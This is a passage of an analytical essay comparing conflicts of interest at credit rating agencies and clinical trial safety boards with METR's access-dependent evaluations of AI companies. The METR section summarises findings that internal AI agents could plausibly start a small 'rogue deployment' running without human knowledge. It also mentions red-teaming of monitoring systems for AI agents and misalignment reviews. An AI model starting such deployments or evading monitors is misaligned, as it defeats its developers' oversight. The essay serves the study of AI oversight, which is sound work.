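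Rating agencies might promote analysts for accuracy, which outside jobs don't reward. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, 2016) found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts, according to Kempf. Kempf found no significant link between accuracy and promotion among analysts who rated mortgage-backed and similar securities, whose ratings failed worst.

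### When reputation keeps a rater honest

The agencies often argued that they couldn't afford to inflate ratings because investors would stop trusting them. This can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that inflating a rating earns an agency *g* in extra business, that the chance of investors finding out is *q*, and that the agency would then lose future business worth *L*. An agency that cares only about money inflates the rating if

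*g* > *qL*

As an invented example, suppose *g*, the agency's gain from inflating a rating, is $1 million, and *L*, its loss if investors find out, is $20 million. If investors have a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss is $2 million and the agency stays honest. If the chance falls to 2 per cent, the expected loss is only $400,000, and the agency profits from inflating the rating.

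A boom weakens an agency's incentive to rate accurately. Few borrowers default, so few bad ratings come to light, and there is more business to win. Efing and Hau draw on several theoretical models to describe other conditions under which reputation fails to keep ratings accurate. Many investors may trust ratings without checking them. Some may prefer inflated ratings, because regulations treat highly rated debt more favourably. And if a few issuers bring most of the work, an agency may lose more by upsetting one of them than by disappointing thousands of investors.

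The Moody's memo gives an insider's account of several of these problems. Ratings take years to prove right or wrong, so agencies found it hard to compete on quality. In some markets, issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the least protection against losses. The memo says that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades.

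The pattern of rating failures broadly fits the pressure to keep repeat business. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* discusses a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010, which found that structured products, Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, also had unusually high default rates for their ratings. The housing crash would have hit those products hard in any case. Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president at Moody's, gave a more direct explanation in testimony reported by HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, saying that nobody at the company objected to an accurate answer unless it threatened market share and revenue.

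The agencies did eventually suffer for their damaged reputations, but only after investors had bought the securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70 per cent between January 2007 and January 2009, although many other shares collapsed in the same crisis.

### Catering or complacency

Some people at the agencies knowingly catered to clients, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. In 2005, an S&P research director wrote that the company could have released a better model months earlier "if we didn't have to massage the sub-prime and Alt - A numbers" to protect its market share (Alt-A loans are a grade safer than subprime). He later called changing criteria to win a deal a bad idea that put the whole business at risk.

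Other remarks suggest that people had deceived themselves. In 2006 an S&P employee wrote that rating agencies had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome", in which captives come to side with their captors, and had mistaken it for creating value for customers. In *Debt Watchdogs*, Morgenson (2008) quotes a Moody's managing director who wrote anonymously in a September 2007 internal survey that the errors made the company look incompetent, or as if it had sold its soul for revenue, "or a little bit of both".

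The Moody's memo is again the best evidence of how the raters saw themselves. It gives two explanations besides market share. The first, which it calls "rating erosion by persuasion", is that bankers and investors continually put reasonable arguments to analysts, and these gradually influenced the analysts' judgement. Each argument could seem sound on its own, so analysts might not notice they were becoming biased, much as auditors can come to accept a client's accounts without noticing any bias.

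The second is erosion from success. The memo describes the teams that rated mortgage securities and derivatives as conscientious people who badly wanted to get the ratings right. But they had rated mortgage securities for 24 years with good results. The memo argues that organisations tend to credit such a record to their own competence when much of it may be luck, and that managers at Moody's may have been content to make the system cheaper and more efficient instead of asking whether it still worked.

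The memo comes closer to the hypothesis than the statistical studies do, because it describes well-meaning experts who became less vigilant as they grew more confident. It is still only partial support, because their confidence came from a good record rather than from being independent, and they were confident in their methods more than in their neutrality. The memo's author was also a senior manager who wrote it after the failures had come to light, and might have found it easier to admit complacency than corruption.

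The agencies were more certain in public. They assured Congress that they could manage their conflicts of interest. In October 2008, S&P's president testified that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts" (quoted in Griffin and Tang). But testimony before Congress is a poor guide to what analysts privately believed.

### What changes without a fee

The rating agencies would fail the test of formal independence in the open letter on embedded evaluators. They did significant business with the issuers they rated, and their pay could depend on reaching a finding that the issuer was willing to publish. Most AI evaluators take no fee from the company they assess, so they don't face the strongest pressure that the agencies faced. In terms of the toy model, the ratings studies mainly show how large the pull of a conflict can be, but little about what happens to vigilance when the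 fee goes away.

The client's freedom to go elsewhere is the part of the credit rating comparison that best applies to AI evaluation. A bank could move its next deal to another agency or ask for a different analyst. An AI company has similar power even over evaluators who take no money, because they depend on it for access.

A bank usually needed a minimum rating to sell a CDO, so it had to find an agency willing to give it one. AI companies, however, can often release a model without a favourable verdict from any outside evaluator. They therefore have less reason to press an evaluator for a good result, but they also lose less by not inviting one at all.

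## Independent committees and blinded assessors in clinical trials

Drug companies fund many of the trials that decide whether they can sell a new medicine, much as borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. To guard against the bias this could cause, trials give some decisions to people with no ties to the company and have others work without knowing which patients got the company's drug. The second protection, blinding, works even on a badly biased judge, because she can't favour a drug without knowing who took it. Research on both protections bears on the hypothesis's third link, in which a conflict of interest sways an honest judge's verdict, but offers much less evidence on whether being called independent makes anyone careless.

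### Who has to be independent

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how the main roles in a trial relate to each other.

| Role | Job | Independent of the sponsor? | Knows who got which treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Starts the trial and takes responsibility for it | Not applicable | Not while the trial is running |
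| Investigator | Runs the trial at a hospital or clinic | Usually not, since the sponsor pays for the work | Not in a double-blind trial |
| Outcome assessor | Decides whether a patient had, say, a heart attack as the trial defines it | Sometimes | Preferably not |
| Data monitoring committee | Reviews accumulating results and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial | Yes | Usually |

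The data monitoring committee, also called a safety board, is often the only group that can see how patients on each treatment are doing while the trial is still running. It needs this information to detect harm. For example, older people have heart attacks anyway, so only a comparison between the groups can show that a drug is causing more of them. Blinding therefore can't protect the committee's judgement, so the FDA relies on the committee's independence instead. That independence is limited, because the sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints the members, and the sponsor decides whether to follow their advice.

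Outcome assessors rarely need to know which treatment each patient received. When a sponsor sets up a committee to classify outcomes, the FDA expects its members to be blinded even if the patients and their doctors are not. The FDA also says the data monitoring committee shouldn't classify outcomes, because it has seen the results for each treatment.

### What happens when the company pays

In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

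| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

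The first ratio means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be very informative.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues compared how the studies allocated patients to treatments, whether they kept track of those patients, and whether they left out inconvenient outcomes. Company-funded studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better on blinding. If bias is responsible, it probably enters in ways the standard checks don't cover. A company can choose a weak competitor or an unsuitable dose before the first patient enrols, or interpret the results generously afterwards. The fourth row of the table suggests that some of the bias comes from interpretation.

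Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, and may fund trials they expect to succeed. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias, but nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so the ratios alone can't show how much of the difference is bias.

Studies without company funding were less favourable to the products, which, like S&P's switch to charging borrowers, counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis. But many of the researchers who ran those studies had other reasons to hope for a particular result, and a less favourable study isn't necessarily more accurate.

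### The safety board of the VIGOR trial

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach and bowel problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. Li reviewed the trial for the FDA in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. The trial was double-blind and enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and an independent committee classified the ulcers and bleeds. On the trial's main measure, 56 patients taking Vioxx had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or perforation, compared with 121 taking naproxen.

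A five-member safety board, chaired by the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, monitored the results during the trial. In June 2006, the broadcaster NPR reported on Merck documents it had obtained about the board's work. According to NPR, the board learned in November 1999 that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had developed serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. The board let the trial continue, although a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials if the drugs were equally risky.

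The board met for the last time in December. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's report at length, says the board decided that the heart problems weren't serious enough to stop the study but that Merck should analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, Merck proposed counting only the heart problems it had heard about by a cut-off date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. As a result, the published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. But Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told Pharm Exec that the board itself had set the date.

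The board told NPR that it couldn't tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. Naproxen might have protected patients by making their blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes an FDA reviewer who pointed out in 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this theory. The reviewer also thought that naproxen looked better for the heart whatever the reason. The explanation made little difference to the patients in the trial, since those on Vioxx were having more heart attacks either way.

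The published paper made the problem hard to see. It gave the risk of ulcers and bleeds for Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks for naproxen relative to Vioxx. Readers therefore saw a ratio of 0.2 for heart attacks, instead of seeing that they were almost five times as common on Vioxx. Blinding could not prevent this, because Merck and its co-authors wrote the paper after they knew which patients had taken which drug.

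### The chair's ties to Merck

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair, according to NPR's report. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off date, he signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. The first cheque, for $15,000, followed within weeks. The safety board had held its last formal meeting by then, but some patients were still taking the drugs. Weinblatt denied any conflict and wrote that "at all times, I exercised my independent medical judgment".

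Another member, David Bjorkman, told NPR that he hadn't advised or spoken for Merck while on the board. After NPR found documents showing otherwise, he checked his records and said he had forgotten giving some talks for the company in the summer of 1999. Conflict-of-interest forms also rely on memory, so even honest people can leave things out. NPR also found that a Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including its private discussions, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said her presence hadn't stifled anyone.

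None of this proves that Merck's money affected the board's decision. The advisory contract came after the last meeting, and NPR's report doesn't show that Weinblatt was expecting it in December. He already owned the stock, but he was one of five members, and he pressed Merck for an analysis that the company wanted to postpone. Five people with no ties to Merck might have looked at the same figures and made the same choice. No document can show what this board would have decided without the ties.

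The board may also have lacked facts. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Krumholz, Hines and colleagues (2007) used court documents to report that some Merck scientists had worried about the drug's effect on the heart since early in its development. Alan Silman, a member of the board, told The Pharmaceutical Journal in 2014 (*Still feeling the Vioxx pain*) that in retrospect the board probably didn't have all the information it needed. He thought the members were open to criticism because Merck was paying them to be independent, and he hadn't served on a company-funded board since.

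The critics had interests of their own. Krumholz and colleagues took part in the litigation at the request of people suing Merck, and the experts who told NPR that the trial should have stopped early already knew the outcome. The critics also disagree about Merck's motives. Berman thinks Merck and others deliberately obscured the risk. Krumholz, who testified against the company, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that he had found nobody in Merck's internal emails who meant any harm, and that "people believed in the drug". If he is right, Vioxx is a better example of honest bias than of favouritism.

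In 2004, the safety board of another Vioxx trial, APPROVe, stopped it after 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had suffered serious blood-clot events such as heart attacks. Merck then withdrew the drug. The split was slightly less uneven than the one the VIGOR board saw, but the APPROVe board couldn't attribute it to the comparison treatment protecting the heart, because a placebo can't do that. The APPROVe board also knew about the earlier warnings.

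The other trial, protocol 078, had no safety board, and even one with ties to Merck might have been better than none. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) describe analyses in which patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of patients on placebo. They report that Merck did not promptly give these analyses to the FDA or publish them. The figures Merck submitted in July 2001 covered only deaths during treatment, with 29 on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo.

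Merck's own inquiry is a better test of the hypothesis than the VIGOR case, in which the chair owned the sponsor's stock and so wouldn't count as formally independent under most current rules. After the withdrawal, six outside directors set up what they called an independent investigation and hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to run it. According to Claims Journal (2006), nobody directly asked the investigators whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck. A lawyer on the team explained that their professional ethics would have required them to disclose any. Martin cited the length of the report, which was favourable to Merck, as evidence of its independence. The team may have had no conflicts and reached the right conclusion, but the hypothesis predicts this kind of confidence in professional status in place of an obvious check.

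### Judges who don't know which result to hope for

Blinding removes the need to trust outcome assessors to be neutral, so comparing blinded with non-blinded assessors shows how much relying on that trust distorts results. The most convincing comparisons come from trials that used both kinds of assessor to judge the same outcome in the same patients. With everything else equal, any difference in the estimated benefit of the treatment should come from what the assessors knew.

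*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, a 2012 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, covered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and non-blinded assessors. Each outcome had two possible values, such as improved or not improved, and most required judgement. The review compared the odds ratios from the two kinds of assessor, with a lower ratio meaning that the treatment looked better. On average, the non-blinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so assessors who knew which patients got the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36 per cent.

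In the typical trial, reclassifying only about 3 per cent of patients accounted for the whole difference. In an invented example, blinded assessors find no improvement in 40 of 100 treated patients and in 50 of 100 others, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. Non-blinded assessors agree on all but six patients, counting three more of the treated patients as improved and three fewer of the others. These six were close calls, and the assessors could probably defend each one, but together they lower the odds ratio to 0.52 and make the treatment look 22 per cent better.

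The review also found no significant difference in bias between non-blinded assessors who were heavily involved in their trial and those who weren't. With so few trials, it could have missed a moderate effect, but it offers no evidence that distance from the trial team reduces bias in assessors who know which treatment each patient received.

In 2013 Hróbjartsson and colleagues did the same for outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of symptoms. Across 16 trials with 2,854 patients, non-blinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68 per cent, although the confidence interval was wide, from 14 to 230 per cent. These biases resemble that of the forensic experts, who favoured the side they believed had hired them, but most of the trial assessors had no client to please.

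### Evidence that blinding matters less

A much larger study found no such effect. MetaBLIND, which Helene Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues published in 2020, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. It compared trials with blinded assessors to trials of similar treatments without them. For outcomes that required an observer's judgement, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and even at the lower end of the interval the exaggeration would be only 14 per cent. Blinding patients and doctors made no clear difference on average either.

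The two findings are hard to reconcile, and each has a weakness. MetaBLIND compared different trials, so a real effect of blinding could be hidden if the non-blinded trials also differed in their patients, doses or general quality. Some trials that reported blinding may also have done it badly. The earlier reviews avoid these problems, but few trials use both kinds of assessor, and researchers probably do so when they already suspect that assessors will be biased. Those trials may therefore show more bias than is usual. Moustgaard and colleagues took their result as a reason to repeat the study, and advised researchers to keep blinding in the meantime.

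Large trials often send patients' records to a central committee, which classifies the outcomes again. In a 2016 Cochrane review, Ndounga Diakou and colleagues compared the committees' classifications with those of on-site assessors in 47 trials with 275,078 participants. The estimated treatment effects were identical on average, with a ratio of 1.00 and a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Many of the on-site assessors were already blinded, which left the committees little bias to correct. The review suggested that a committee helps most when on-site assessors know the treatment and the outcome is easy to misjudge.

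A central committee also depends on others to send it the right cases. The VIGOR trial blinded patients and doctors and had an independent committee for stomach and bowel outcomes, but these precautions couldn't correct for the exclusion of three heart attacks that happened after the cut-off date.

### Loyalty to a treatment

Researchers who compare two kinds of psychotherapy seldom have company funding, but many have developed one of the therapies, trained in it or argued for it in print. Psychologists call this attachment researcher allegiance. In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiance and which therapy did better. A correlation that high would let a reader predict most results from allegiance alone.

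Later estimates are much lower. Thomas Munder and colleagues pooled 30 meta-analyses in 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.26, which would explain about 7 per cent of the variation in results. The correlation also doesn't show that allegiance causes the results. Psychotherapists may become loyal to a therapy because it works, and then find that it works again. But a researcher who has spent a career on one therapy may be better at training therapists in it than in its rival, and so run a lopsided comparison without noticing.

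AI evaluators can feel a similar loyalty to a benchmark they designed or a forecast they published.

### What the rules ask of committee members

The FDA's 2024 draft says that members of a data monitoring committee should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving, and no other role in the trial. It also says that comparisons between treatments should be discussed in a closed session, attended only by the members and the statistician presenting the analysis. The chair's stock in Merck would now go against the recommendation on financial relationships.

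The draft also covers allegiance. It says that people with strong views on the merits of the treatments may have an intellectual conflict of interest and are usually unsuitable, and it asks sponsors to screen candidates for this. The standard is demanding, and because sponsors judge whose views are too strong, they could use it to keep out a known sceptic.

Stricter rules could also make it harder to recruit experts. The FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have probably had some contact with companies in their field. The statistician David DeMets similarly said in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that safety boards might lose expertise if trials demanded absolute separation. The problem is worse in AI evaluation, because far fewer people understand frontier models than understand arthritis.

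FDA guidance on data monitoring committees isn't binding, and the law requires a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent. The 2024 version of the guidance is meant to replace the one from 2006, but Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes it as neither final nor in effect. *FDA Advisory Committees*, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, called for more transparency about how the FDA decides whether its own advisory committee members have conflicts of interest.

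### What carries over to AI evaluation

An AI evaluator usually knows whose model she is testing, and often has to, because nobody can hide a company's name from someone who is reviewing its risk report or interviewing its staff. In that work she resembles a member of a safety board, so readers have to rely on her independence and on whatever makes her check her own reasoning. The VIGOR board faced a similar problem. It had alarming figures, a reassuring explanation that nobody had tested, and a sponsor that controlled the analysis.

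Other parts of her job are more like an outcome assessor's. She doesn't need to know which company made a model to decide whether a transcript shows it giving dangerous help or trying to deceive the user, so blinding is sometimes possible. Blinding matters most for close calls. If a company's model fails 10 of 200 tests and its evaluator generously reclassifies four of the failures as passes, the failure rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent. She would still agree with a blinded colleague on 98 per cent of the tests, so statistics on how often graders agree would not reveal the problem.

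Applying the 36 per cent figure to AI evaluators would be a mistake, because medical assessors who know the treatment usually hope that it works, while evaluators may hope that a model passes, hope to catch it out, or not care. MetaBLIND also does not rule out an average bias close to zero. The method carries over better, since some graders could score transcripts knowing the company while others scored the same transcripts without knowing it. The gap between their scores would measure how much that knowledge affects their verdicts. Telling only some of the informed graders that they count as independent would show whether the label widens the gap.

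## Dependence on company access in AI evaluation

A grader can score a transcript without knowing which company made the model, but if the model is unreleased, only that company can supply the transcript. This is true even if the grader holds no shares in the company and takes no fee from it. METR has published the terms of several of its 2026 engagements, so readers can see in some detail how dependence on access affects a report. This record is mainly relevant to the hypothesis's third link, that a residual conflict sways the verdict. METR's comments on its own work also give some indication of whether it has become less vigilant, which is the second link.

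### What a company controls

A company decides which models and data evaluators see, how long they have, what they may publish and whether to invite them back. Each of these decisions can lead evaluators to write a more favorable report, even if nobody asks them to.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment of the company, though the access still exceeded METR's expectations. An evaluator who is refused knows there is a gap and may be able to tell readers about it. She is less likely to notice a gap if she never makes the request, whether because she expects a refusal or because the documents she was given led her to other questions. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR may not have needed them, since it was measuring the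 speed of research from records and interviews. But readers usually can't tell whether an evaluator left something out because she thought it was unimportant or because she thought it was hopeless to ask.

A clean result is less reassuring when the evaluator had little time. METR's list of its work includes two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR reports finding several new weaknesses each time. Suppose some other flaw has a 10 per cent chance of turning up in any given week. An evaluator would find it 27 per cent of the time in three weeks and 69 per cent of the time in eleven. A truthful report that the flaw was not found would therefore be much less reassuring after three weeks than after eleven. An evaluator with less time also has to rely more on analyses the company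 has already prepared.

A company's right to redact a report can affect what evaluators write as well as what readers see. If the company will probably remove a piece of evidence, the evaluator has less reason to build an argument on it and may organise her report around figures the company will leave in. Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch her mistakes. METR (2026) limits information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. This is sensible security, but it prevents most of an evaluator's colleagues from checking her draft against the evidence.

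The hope of being given access again probably affects evaluators mostly by making them tactful. They may raise an objection in a meeting but leave it out of the report, or accept a redaction that isn't worth a quarrel, much as a rating agency might give a regular customer the benefit of the doubt. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. That is true of access, but Anthropic can't take back a report that METR has already published, so METR has some power as long as it is willing to publish things the company dislikes.

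### The Frontier Risk Report

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR mainly examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

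Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and showed the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response but, unlike in some earlier engagements, did not need their approval to publish.

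Any of the companies could also leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves.

A company's silent exit can distort a report's findings even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose ten companies take part, two of them have something alarming to hide, and one of those two leaves. Readers would then see a problem at one company in nine instead of two in ten. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but readers would have no way to know if one had. The option to leave also gives companies influence even if they never use it, because an evaluator who wants to keep all her participants has a reason to avoid upsetting them until they have approved the material.

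The redactions are similarly hard for outsiders to judge. METR wrote that it mentioned them explicitly only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and it wrote that this affected the design of the pilot, including the option of silent exit. It also affected smaller decisions, such as METR's "relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which presumably made it easier for rivals to take part but also protected the worst performer from some embarrassment.

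METR also left out some unflattering claims because, it said, each was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims from any report, so this isn't an admission that METR suppressed them to please a company, although one reader's comment under the report's summary describes it that way. Still, METR mentioned the cuts in its paragraph about working relationships, so it evidently saw some connection between the two.

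METR didn't say whether flattering claims had to pass the same test. If they did, the cuts made the report more concise without favouring the companies. If METR cut weak unflattering claims but kept weak flattering ones, the report would lean towards the companies, even though METR could defend every cut. Deciding what is "particularly relevant" also takes judgement, and the experiments on conflicted judges found that bias enters through judgement.

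METR wrote that it stood by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. That assurance is weak evidence, since the forensic experts who favoured the side that had hired them were also confident in their objectivity. METR's other admissions are more informative. In the experiments by Ehrlinger and colleagues, people admitted to more bias in their judgements in general than in the ones they had just made, whereas METR admitted that a conflict had influenced the report it was publishing and named decisions it had affected. An organisation that thought its independence guaranteed its neutrality would have had little reason to admit this, so the admission is modest evidence against the hypothesis's first two links, at least for METR in May.

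The admission covers the process and some judgement calls, but not the conclusions. METR would have limited it in this way whether its conclusions were sound or it had a blind spot about them. Its candour may even make readers too trusting, as when patients put more trust in surgeons who admitted a bias towards surgery.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. That is roughly 28 weeks of work for one person, which isn't much for a question on which Anthropic's staff disagreed.

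METR had much better access than usual. Its list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

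Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The contract allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

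The main evidence readers can still check is a benchmark index. By that measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Readers with only the public evidence therefore can't tell whether progress has barely sped up or nearly tripled in speed. To narrow that range, they have to trust METR, which said readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

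Even some people at METR had only the redacted assessment to go on. Cotra, a METR employee, hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version before writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra noted that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration were redacted, but still called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Trusting METR may well be reasonable. But if METR made a mistake in weighing the redacted evidence, few of the people now relying on its conclusion could find it, which is a problem for the audience's half of the fourth link.

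Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive, according to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa. This reason is plausible, and someone worried about the pace of AI development might support it. But the evidence that would most help a rival is likely to be evidence of the fastest progress, which is also the most alarming. Even a company that redacted only trade secrets could therefore leave the public with a less alarming picture than its evaluators saw.

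A cancelled check may matter more than redactions. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had seen the redacted evidence and could describe it in general terms, but it had no finding on computing power to describe. Readers know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

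### What the contract doesn't tell you

The terms of METR's engagements varied a good deal, even with the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under the most restrictive terms in October, for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Review of misalignment section, October | Acceleration assessment, November |
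|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic's internal data, plus interviews |
| What a company could do | Leave silently, redact or anonymise | Veto the review or redact any part | Decline requests, redact non-public information |
| What it removed | Some supporting details | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

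Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely but removed nothing from it, while it removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less power. The subject matter probably explains the difference, since an assessment of how fast a company is improving its models contains more that competitors would want. A company's contractual power over a report is therefore a poor guide to what it actually removes.

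The number of redactions can also be a poor guide to their importance. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato said none of the missing material affected METR's conclusions. The evidence redacted in November, by contrast, was central.

### Anthropic's definition of independence

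On October 15, when the acceleration assessment was nearly over, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions.

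In the announcement, Anthropic said evaluators need independence, which it defined as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Its stated reasons for not publishing everything itself included commercial secrecy and the risk of helping malicious actors.

The word "operationally" makes this definition stricter than most. Taken literally, it would be hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, since she works at the company's desks, on its computers and with its data. METR also says that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic may have meant only that an evaluator should be able to survive as an organisation without the company. METR probably could, because it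 works with several developers. But METR can't produce its report on Anthropic's internal research without Anthropic's permission, and the looser reading of the definition doesn't cover that dependence.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now the company decides both, and an evaluator whose request is refused has no rule to cite. The open letter on embedded evaluators proposes such rules, but they are not binding.

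### METR's criticism of Anthropic

If access dependence had made METR timid, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports should have been mild. They weren't.

In May, METR faulted the staff survey's sample and framing and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also found that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

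In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were convincing. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and said none altered its conclusions.

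The November review is the best example of what access can achieve. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under 2. It added that the overall factor might plausibly have passed 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An outsider with only the public report could not have found this gap between the versions, which Brinsa, who describes the exchange, considers the most important part of the story.

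METR also kept its access to Anthropic after criticising the company. After the May review, Anthropic let METR carry out the acceleration assessment and test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. This makes the fear of exclusion look exaggerated, at least with Anthropic in a year when it had publicly promised more outside scrutiny. METR still seems to think the risk is real. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

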